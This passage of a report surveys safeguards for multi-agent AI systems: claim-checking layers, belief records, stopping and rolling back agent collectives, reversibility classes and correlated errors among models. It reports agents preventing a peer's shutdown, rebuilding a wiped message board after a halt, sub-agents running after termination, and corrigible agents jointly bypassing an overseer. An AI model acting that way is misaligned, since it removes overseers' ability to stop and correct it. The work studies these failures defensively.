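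- The price follows from the confirmed record, so the layer passes it on.
- The word "sealed" contradicts the record, so the layer blocks the message and returns it to the search agent with the evidence and a request to rewrite it.
- The record neither supports nor contradicts the delivery date, so the layer treats it as unverified and keeps it out of the trusted record.

How the layer handles unverified claims depends on its mode. In the fastest mode, it forwards them with a warning label. In the balanced mode, it verifies claims from influential agents, such as hubs, and labels the rest. In the strict mode, it tries to verify all of them. If the search agent keeps repeating a false claim, the layer eventually removes the claim and lets the rest of the message through so that the work doesn't stall.

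Xie and colleagues tested the layer on three frameworks, using false claims that ranged from plain to disguised. They compared it with agents that review their own messages, a guard that accepts or rejects whole messages, and a guard that controls which agent may act next.

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
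| Guard on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Guard on who acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |
| Lineage layer, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Lineage layer, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Lineage layer, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

The two guards kept out many false claims but often stopped the work too. The lineage layer did better because it could remove one claim and keep the rest of the message. These are average results, and the weakest were much lower. On LangGraph, the fastest mode kept only 58% of results clean in one setting, and even the strict mode kept only 77% clean in another.

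Detecting false claims did very little unless the layer also acted on them. When Xie and colleagues switched off blocking and rollback but left the screening on, 3% of results were free of the false claim and the system used about 35,000 tokens in total, compared with 2% and about 7,400 tokens with no defence. The share of results free of the false claim was 14% without the screening and 40% without splitting messages into claims, though the latter varied widely between runs.

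In the spread model, the layer mainly reduced β. On LangGraph, the fitted value fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the fastest mode, and the share of agents that held the false claim at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But the fitted δ was zero, so βλ still exceeded it, and the criterion would have predicted growth even though most agents never adopted the claim before the work ended.

The balanced mode is probably the best choice for most purposes. It did nearly as well as the strict mode with about half the tokens, because it concentrated the checks on agents whose errors spread furthest. Yu and colleagues found a similar benefit from choosing carefully which agent to help. They identified the agent whose work had deteriorated more than its inputs could explain, and gave that agent documents relevant to the task. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than in a system without such documents,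 and token use was 16% higher.

The layer's checks are only as reliable as its sources. Xie and colleagues built a knowledge base to check claims against for their tests, but a purchasing agent that meets a new supplier may have nothing comparable. Many of the most important claims, such as whether the supplier will deliver on time, would then remain unverified. A false claim that enters the confirmed record could be worse than one in an ordinary message, because the layer would block anyone who contradicted it. The layer also needs access to every message, which is much easier to arrange inside one company than between several. And withdrawing a claim from a conversation doesn't reverse a payment that an agent has already made because of it.

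### Recording why a belief changed

Tracking claims in messages still leaves open what an agent does with a claim once it has accepted it. Like the agents in the AI Village, it may remember the conclusion and lose the source. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore want agents to keep an explicit record of each belief that guides their actions. The record has five parts:

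- how strongly the agent holds the belief
- how uncertain it is
- the evidence behind it
- how reliable the sources are
- how open the belief is to manipulation, for example through flattery or urgency

A filter compares the size of a change in belief with the evidence for it before an agent makes the change. If a sales agent tells a purchasing agent that "smart buyers are moving fast on this one", the message contains no new fact about the bearings for sale, so it should not make the purchasing agent much more confident in them. A delivery record from an independent customer could justify a larger change.

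Li and colleagues weight agreement among agents separately, multiplying its influence by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor falls if the agents rely on the same source, offer little evidence, seem to coordinate or all belong to one cluster. If four agents recommend a supplier and their records all lead back to one test, the purchasing agent should count that test once. Whether recommendations share a source made the difference between 97% and 70% confidence in the earlier example, and an agent cannot tell this from the recommendations alone.

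Li and colleagues built a prototype and tested parts of it. In 1,013 cases of deception with text and images, it cut unsafe responses from 68% to 8% and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 attacks on agents that use tools, direct agents chose the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time, and the filter stopped all of these attempts. These results are encouraging for individual decisions, but the tests didn't measure whether a false claim spreads through a group or show that the factor for agreement can distinguish honest consensus from repetition.

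Recording everything also has drawbacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an extra layer can introduce its own errors and may add little to short, harmless tasks. A record of which beliefs are easiest to manipulate would help a manipulator, especially if it described a human user. For the purchasing agent, recording only each claim's source and evidence would provide much of the benefit with less of this risk.

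Even a complete record of sources can make them look more independent than they are. Two agents may cite different websites that both copied the same press release. They may also read the same drawing separately and make the same mistake because they run on the same model, which tracing their sources would not reveal.

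## Stopping, undoing and restarting a collective

Even with good checks, some errors will spread before anyone notices them. Suppose the purchasing agent has ordered 105,000 bearings because another agent misread 10.5K on a chart. The manufacturer then has four separate tasks:

- stop the effect, by blocking the order and any payment for it
- keep it stopped, because a planning agent that still sees a shortage may place the order again
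- repair the damage, by cancelling contracts and recovering money that has already gone out
- restart useful work, since the factory still needs 10,500 bearings

Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the others. A gateway can block a payment in a second, while a dispute with the supplier may last months. Shutting down every agent completes the first two tasks but leaves the factory without bearings.

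### Reaching every task in time

Suppose each task starts three more tasks one minute after it begins, and does so only once. After t minutes, the number of tasks is

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^t = (3^(t+1) − 1) / 2.

A stop order has to reach 4 tasks if it arrives after one minute, 40 after three minutes and 364 after five.

Whether a stop order reaches every task also depends on its route. If it passes from each task to its sub-tasks and every handover takes a minute, an order that starts after five minutes never catches up, because new tasks appear as fast as it travels. If each handover takes 15 seconds, it catches up a minute and a half later, when there are 1,093 tasks. A gateway that every task must pass through to act avoids this delay, because closing it stops them all at once. A cap on the number of tasks also helps, even if the order never arrives. Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents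 can keep running unseen after their supervisor has terminated.

A stop command can also report success while the work continues. In tests for *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. OpenAI's Codex CLI, a similar coding agent, stopped the task properly. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks for building agents, and in every one an action could still take effect after a pause, a cancellation or a timeout. Five of the frameworks let an agent ask a person for approval before it acts, but the request paused only its own branch of the work, so a parallel action could go ahead while the person was still deciding.

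On realistic customer-service tasks, models tended to make changes one at a time, so this gap rarely appeared. Khan also built an external gate that every action had to pass. It blocked all the violations found in the tests and added about a millisecond per action, but it cannot stop an action that does not go through it.

Some work is designed to continue after the agent that started it has stopped, such as a job scheduled for the next day. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential may not affect credentials derived from it. Stopping an agent can also trigger new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a task that starts when an agent's regular signal disappears. Someone has to disable that task before stopping the agent.

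### How much to stop

Once other agents have used a faulty output, stopping only the agent that produced it is usually not enough, and stopping every agent wastes good work. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that records which agent read which output. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the system traces everything that depended on it. It can then quarantine every agent the fault has reached, or make a selective cut that blocks only harmful actions, such as payments, and lets those agents continue their other work.

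They compared this with the controls built into Google's A2A and the LangGraph framework.

| Control | Runs with no faulty action after the alert | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
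| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The agents in these runs followed scripts, and the alert always identified the right output. Real alerts would often be less accurate, since automatic methods frequently misidentify the step that caused a failure. Zhan and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which language models controlled lamps and announcements in real rooms and one of them read a corrupted calendar entry. No wrong action took effect after the alert. When the error began with the main planning agent, quarantine stopped the building's assistant from answering at all, while with the selective cut it still answered five of six questions correctly.

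Airlock can't trace anything until it receives the agents' records. With 63 simulated sites on two machines, the records arrived up to 91 seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs was free of faulty actions after the alert. Airlock also doesn't correct faulty information that agents have already taken in. In another test, an assistant had stored a faulty schedule in its memory before the alert, and after that it answered no questions correctly under any of the controls.

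### Keeping it stopped while agents adapt

A halt may not last. In the July 2026 incident that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI halted its experiments and wiped the repository that agents were using as a message board. But according to Zhan and colleagues, newly started agents had built a replacement within two days.

Ordinary improvement can also undermine a restriction, even if every agent stays within its role. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) illustrates this with a delivery company. Planning agents issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first, every delivery needs a fresh route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Over time, the checkers learn to save verified routes for reuse and the repair agents learn to restore broken links, which makes deliveries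 faster. But when the supervisor next closes a region, a checker sends a saved route over a repaired link to a dispatcher, and vehicles keep arriving.

Han and Boyle call a collective reversible if an authorised supervisor can withdraw one of its capabilities, keep it withdrawn while the agents adapt, and later restore useful cooperation. To express this precisely, let h be the collective's history and current state. Let J_auth(h) be the interventions that the supervisor is authorised to make and can carry out in time. For each intervention J, Risk_h(J) is the worst-case probability of the prohibited effect over a fixed period, allowing for a stated range of adaptations by the agents. Service_h(J) is the useful work that continues. With a risk ceiling ε and a service floor u, the feasible interventions are

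F_h = { J in J_auth(h) : Risk_h(J) ≤ ε and Service_h(J) ≥ u }.

The collective stays correctable as it grows if F_h always contains at least one intervention. It need not be the same one throughout. Suppose the ceiling is a 1% chance of a delivery into the closed region, and the floor is 80% of normal deliveries elsewhere. With invented figures, the delivery company might look like this:

| Intervention | Risk before the agents learn | Risk afterwards | Service | Feasible afterwards? |
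|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes | 0.5% | 60% | 90% | No, the risk is too high |
| Require a current permit for each dispatch | 0.5% | 0.5% | 85% | Yes |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | 0% | No, service is too low |

Withholding routes worked only because dispatchers needed fresh ones. A permit check at dispatch still works after the agents learn to save routes, because a saved route doesn't include a current permit. In the purchasing chain, removing a bad supplier from search results would fail once agents had saved its old quotes, but blocking payments to it would still work.

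The supervisor has to introduce the new control before the old one stops working, which Han and Boyle call a control handoff. The supervisor retires the old control only after testing that the replacement blocks the prohibited effect without cutting service too far, obtaining the right to use it, and carrying over any restriction already in force. It is hard to know when to do this because deliveries and compliance look normal until someone tries to close a region. Han and Boyle therefore propose a record for each control that lists its assumptions and the events that should trigger a new test. For the permit check, one such event would be a dispatcher delegating its authority to another agent.

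Repair agents create a more direct conflict. If the supervisor cuts a link to stop deliveries, a repair agent may see only a broken link and build another. The restriction has to hold on every path, including the alternative paths that fault tolerance depends on finding. Han and Boyle suggest letting repair agents propose new links but not activate them. A separate process that the agents can't modify would approve a repair only if it kept risk below the ceiling and service above the floor. This would delay urgent repairs, including harmless ones.

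The paper is a research agenda. It reports no experiments and doesn't show that a real collective can meet the condition while it keeps learning. The worst-case risk is also hard to estimate, because it depends on which adaptations someone thought to include. Han and Boyle leave open the case where agents belong to several organisations, so no supervisor controls every copy of a saved route or every way to act on it.

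### When agents prefer not to wait

So far the agents have bypassed restrictions unintentionally, but they may also have reasons to avoid being stopped. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found that tested models sometimes acted to prevent a peer's shutdown. A stop order should therefore not depend on other agents to pass it on.

Game theory suggests another reason, which doesn't depend on loyalty between agents. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled one agent that can act immediately, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Acting is worth u, which may be positive or negative, to both the agent and the person, and switching off is worth zero. The person knows u, but the agent is unsure of it. If the person always decides correctly, waiting can only help, because the person blocks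 the action whenever u is negative.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extended this to several agents and a person who makes mistakes. The person approves a single action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is willing to wait exactly when

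|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it is willing to wait for a decision on its proposed action. An agent that is confident the action is good would rather act than risk a mistaken refusal, and one that is confident the action is bad would rather switch off.

They then asked whether individually corrigible agents are also corrigible as a group. Their main analysis has two agents and one overseer. The agents choose at the same time without communicating, and both receive the same actual payoff. Their beliefs about that payoff may differ, but each knows what the other believes.

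In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign and a marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so their joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. Alone, each agent would wait, since it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. Together, they expect the following payoffs, with agent 1's listed first.

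| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, agent 1 expects 0.39, but it could get 0.41 by acting. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 expects 0.10 from acting and only 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Neither can then do better by changing its choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in which neither agent randomises. Both expect less than if they had both waited. Each bypasses the manager because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money.

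This can't happen when the values of the actions add up. Agrawal and colleagues proved that if the joint value is u₁ + u₂, agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together, and that the result extends to any number of agents. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it doesn't affect the choice. Even a small departure from additivity can matter. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5 for σ = β = 1, so it waits. If running both actions brings a bonus of 0.15, the agent's action adds 0.55 when the other agent acts, and the agent no longer waits.

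The advertising example is close to the threshold, and it assumes a rather unreliable manager. With β = 1, the manager approves a single campaign worth 1 only 73% of the time. The same formulas imply that agent 1 would wait even when agent 2 acts if β were below about 0.42, meaning the manager approved such a campaign more than about 92% of the time. Giving each campaign its own budget should also help, because the value of running both would be closer to the sum of their separate values.

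The game describes ideal agents that maximise expected value, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test language models. Communication could help agents agree to wait, or help them mislead one another. Agrawal and colleagues expect agents to be harder to keep corrigible when they have different principals, which is the usual situation in trade between firms.

### What can be undone

After a stop, an operator may be able to return an agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. This removes false beliefs acquired since the checkpoint, but it doesn't cancel an order or unsend an email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the same distinction between an agent's context, which can always be rolled back, and the outside world, which can be rolled back only partly.

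The usual way to reverse effects on the outside world is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a payment. The idea comes from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting long transactions into steps and giving each a compensating step. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this to agents. If an action fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, the software uses a log to compensate for completed actions, starting with those that depend on others. If the purchasing agent has ordered bearings and then booked a truck to collect them, the software cancels the truck first. A compensating action can itself fail, for instance if the supplier refuses to take the bearings back.

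Before an agent acts, it would help to know how hard the action will be to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of reversibility and uses them to label 536 tools that agents can call.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | 333 (62%) |
| R1, restorable | A saved copy of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, and no outsider who has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 (6%) |
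| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 (3%) |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7%) |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible, as when an outsider has read a secret | Never act alone | 115 (21%) |

More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in the irreversible class. But these labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi made with help from AI. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, he agreed with only 75 and chose a higher class for 67. The class can also depend on details that aren't in the tool's name. For example, closing a browser tab permanently loses an unsaved draft in some browsers and text editors but not in others.

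Their recovery tests show that restoring an earlier state can destroy work that someone else has done since, a problem that matters more when many agents share files and databases. When a colleague edited a different paragraph after the agent's edit, restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all four test cases. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the colleague's work in all four. If both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a test with Git, which tracks versions of code, a command meant to undo the agent's latest change removed a colleague's later change from the history and left the agent's in place. These were small, selected cases, so they don't measure how often recovery fails.

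Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their rules would have required approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a specific action. Their rules would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that requires approval before any change would have paused 18. The improvement came entirely from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, this added only nine requests for approval, raising the total from 1,895 to 1,904. But both approaches would interrupt people about 1.6 times per run, which could lead them to approve requests reflexively and make oversight useless.

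### When a rollback pays twice

Few systems offer a way to undo what agents have done. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It found 269 that deal with retrieving stored information and 27 that offer any form of rollback. Even the count of 27 overstates what is available for mistakes in the outside world, because it combines correcting an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an external effect such as a payment. The survey doesn't cover every relevant work, but the gap is large enough that a different selection would probably not close it.

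Rollback can also cause new damage. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that sends $500 and then crashes. The framework restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent has no memory of paying and pays again. Banks can normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the restored agent generates a new number, so the bank treats the second request as a new payment and the recipient gets $1,000. In a test with a simulated bank, all ten runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, while none of the ten runs without a restore did.

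Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. If a restored agent tries to repeat a payment, a language model compares the request with the log, and the software returns the recorded result without paying again. If the request differs in substance, such as naming a new recipient, the software blocks it until someone explicitly approves a new course of action. They had not yet built this system, and the language model's comparison could be wrong. For invoices, it may be enough for ordinary software to derive the payment reference from the invoice number, so that a second attempt to pay invoice 381 carries the same reference as the first.

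Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five agent frameworks resume interrupted work and found that no two behaved alike. CrewAI repeated completed work, although its documentation said it wouldn't. LangGraph kept completed work after a planned pause but repeated some of it after a crash. When several processes resumed the same paused run at once, each usually carried out the approved action, so one person's approval could lead to several payments.

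### Restarting, and the lesson of trading halts

Restarting should require more evidence than stopping. A suspicious invoice may be enough to freeze payments for an hour, but the manufacturer should know what went wrong before it lifts the freeze. Han and Boyle therefore suggest giving different parties the rights to stop and to restart. An authorised stop would take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards, while a restart would need new evidence and independent approval. The agents could keep knowledge that is still reliable, such as which suppliers make sealed bearings, but approvals from before the stop would no longer count.

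Stock exchanges have decades of experience pausing large groups of traders, many of them automated. The United States introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply late in the afternoon. Trading resumes after a short halt without anyone having to show that the cause has gone, which the restart that Han and Boyle propose would require.

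Some evidence suggests that halts help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic five-second pause in an important futures contract interrupted a rapid fall, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. In March 2020 the 7% rule halted the whole market four times. A working group of exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the halts had calmed trading and that traders had not rushed to sell as the market neared the threshold. However, the group was reviewing its own industry's rules, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without halts.

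Other evidence on trading halts is less favourable. In 1994, Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared halts in individual New York stocks with similar price moves without a halt. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230% higher and volatility was 50% to 115% higher than after the comparable moves. Exchanges may have called halts when the news was more dramatic, which could explain part of the difference. China's experience in January 2016 was worse. Its new rules paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later it closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rules. Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders hurry to sell before a halt locks them in.

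Agents that know a threshold could behave the same way. If a marketplace freezes all orders once prices rise 10%, purchasing agents may rush to buy at 8%. A less predictable threshold would weaken this incentive but would also make planning harder for honest firms.

The flash crash also shows the limits of pausing one part of a connected system. While the futures contract recovered, many individual stocks kept falling, and some traded for a cent. Exchanges later repaired part of the damage by cancelling trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the worst of the crash, but someone who had sold at a 55% loss got nothing back.

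Exchanges can do all this because every trade passes through them and their members have accepted the rules in advance. The closest equivalent in the purchasing chain is the payment company, which could hold every payment to a suspect supplier for a day. It could not cancel contracts the purchasing agents had already signed, or stop the agents from paying another way.

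## Diversity and correlated errors

A firm needs fewer halts and refunds if a second agent catches a mistake before anyone acts on it. This works only if the second agent doesn't share the weakness that caused the mistake.

Suppose the manufacturer has three agents check every invoice before it pays. They can differ in three ways:

- **Models.** The agents can run on models from different developers, which helps against mistakes that come from a model's training.
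- **Information.** One agent can see the signed order, another the past invoices and a third the delivery note, which helps when one of the documents is wrong.
- **Roles.** One agent can look for reasons to reject the invoice while another checks the arithmetic, which helps when an agent could have found a mistake but didn't look for it.

One kind of diversity can't replace another. If three different models all read the same forged order, they will probably all approve the invoice. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports a similar problem with models from three developers that judged how real events had turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the actual gain was smaller. The models often failed on the same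 questions, typically because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

### How many independent agents a group is worth

The error correlation, r, measures how strongly two agents tend to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of 200 faulty invoices. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 2 of the same invoices. If they both miss 11, or 5.5% of the total, then

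r = (0.055 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

If either of two checkers can stop a payment, a faulty invoice gets through only when both miss it. When each checker misses 10% of faulty invoices, both miss 1% of them if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), 5.5% at r = 0.5 and 10% at r = 1, where the second checker adds nothing.

For larger groups, count each agent's error as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of this number. The average error of N agents then has variance

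(N × v + N(N − 1) × r × v) / N² = (v/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r).

The first term comes from the agents individually, and the second from the overlap between every pair. The average of M independent agents has variance v/M. If the two variances are equal, then

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

M is the effective number of agents, and it approaches 1/r as N grows. The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 to account for how people from the same area tend to give similar answers.

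| Agents | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.43 |

At a correlation of r = 0.7, ten agents count as about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more can't raise the total above 1.43. Three agents with r = 0.4 count as more than that, so a buyer with a correlated group gains more from reducing r than from adding agents.

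The effective number measures how much random variation a group averages out, but not how often the group is right. Suppose copies of a model answer two-choice questions, and each copy is right 90% of the time on the easier 60% of questions and 30% of the time on the harder 40%. A single copy is then right 66% of the time. A large group of copies will almost always vote for the right answer on the easier questions and the wrong one on the harder questions, so it is right only 60% of the time. Here r is 0.39, so the group counts as up to 2.6 agents, yet it is right less often than a single copy.

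### Ten copies in a prediction market

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested what a group of copies of the same model adds. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if an answer is correct, so the price reflects their combined opinion. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, traded on two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each copy started with $100 and bought shares in an answer when its confidence in that answer was higher than the price.

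The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, a difference within the margin of error. The paper also lists 67.6% as the score of a market in which one of the ten traders was told to bet against the truth. Two other runs with ten honest copies scored 68.0% and 70.4%. These results suggest that the market didn't improve accuracy, but they don't establish that it reduced accuracy. Markets with 5 to 40 copies did no better.

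Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the preferred one. They compared Tulu 3, an open model, before and after this step. r rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. They think the training concentrates a model's answers on the kind people prefer, so copies that used to disagree now give the same answer.

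Preference training also made the larger model more accurate, from 67.9% to 78.1%. Even three independent agents with an accuracy of 67.9% would reach only 76% by majority vote. The trained model is therefore still the better choice, but extra copies of it would probably add little.

Begin and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the correlation, including varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

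| Change | r | Accuracy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert | 0.60 to 0.44 | 70.4% to 73.2% | Someone has to write and test the roles |
| Different temperatures | 0.60 to 0.45 | 70.4% to 66.0% | Some answers get worse |
| Different models | 0.68 to 0.40 | No matching figure | A second model to buy, test and secure |

The gain in accuracy from different roles is within the margin of error, but the roles did no visible harm. The figures for different models are averages over four model families.

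A low r is not always a good sign. When every copy ran at a very high temperature, r fell to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62% because the copies made more random mistakes. The traders told to bet against the truth had an r of −0.33 with the honest ones, lower than any remedy achieved, and they made the market worse.

Most of the models in the study were small, and models may share TruthfulQA's misconceptions more than they share other errors. On two-choice questions, all the agents that are wrong also have to give the same answer. On open questions, agents can give different wrong answers, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the right answer can then win with less than half the votes. For example, the right price wins if four of ten agents report it and the other six each report a different wrong price.

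### Are different vendors enough?

Different models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on four-choice exam questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 open models on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages count only the cases where both models were wrong, so they can't be used as r in the formula above.

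Models from the same company shared slightly more errors, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger one. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Choosing models from different companies therefore does not guarantee that the models themselves differ.

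Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports even higher correlations. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were already known, and the correlations between their errors ranged from r = 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula above, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

But this probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, which raises r even if the forecasts are unrelated. For example, suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happen. Their errors would have an r of 0.86. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by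 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness.

Li and Hai (2026) avoid this problem in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers about common misconceptions. In their statistical model, each agent gives every case a hidden score that determines its vote. The correlation between two agents' hidden scores, c, is usually higher than r. It was typically about 1 between repeated samples from the same model, and averaged about 0.6 between open models from different families.

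Each hidden score has a part that all the agents share and a part specific to the agent. In a very large group, the specific parts cancel out but the shared part remains. If each agent is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority vote can therefore never fall below

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and c = 0.6, a single agent is wrong 20% of the time and even an unlimited number of agents would be wrong 14% of the time.

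Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied a broader pool of current models, which grew to include 67 models from 21 providers. In a test of 15 of them, models from the same provider had an average r of 0.53 on a mix of benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for models from different providers. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after allowing for ability and type of task. So most of the benefit seems to come from using different models instead of copies of one, and using different providers adds only a little more.

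Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often every model fails at once. Suppose two groups of three agents each answer four questions. In the first group, all three agents miss the first question, and each agent misses a different one of the other three. In the second group, a different pair of agents misses each of the first three questions, and no agent misses the fourth. In both groups, each agent misses two questions and each pair shares one miss, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet all three agents fail together on one question in the first group and on none in the second.

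| Question | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, each agent misses two questions and each pair misses one together, so r is zero for every pair. Yet a majority vote gets three questions right in group 1 and only one in group 2. If someone could always pick the best answer, group 2 would do better, with all four right compared with three in group 1.

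All 67 models got 5.2% of a set of competition maths problems wrong, about two and a half times the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That estimate rests on only 17 problems. When every model is wrong, voting or choosing among their answers can't help. The manufacturer would need a different kind of check, such as ordinary software that compares two totals or a person who measures a sample bearing.

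### How agents settle on the same choice

Agents can also behave alike when there is no right answer. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, others were told to match an unseen partner, and the rest were told to avoid a match.

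| Task | Two people match | Two copies of one model match | Two different models match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Avoid a match | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models were better than people at choosing the same answer as each other and worse at choosing different ones. Their written reasoning often included the right strategy of picking something obscure, but copies of a model may well pick the same obscure option. They were better at choosing different answers when told to list many options and pick one at random.

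If a large bearing factory closes, hundreds of purchasing agents that run on the same model may all turn to the same alternative supplier and overwhelm it. Ordinary software could easily prevent this by choosing at random among the acceptable suppliers.

Agents can also develop shared habits through repeated contact. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. Each agent in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five meetings, and nobody told them they belonged to a population. In three of the four models tested, all the agents were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

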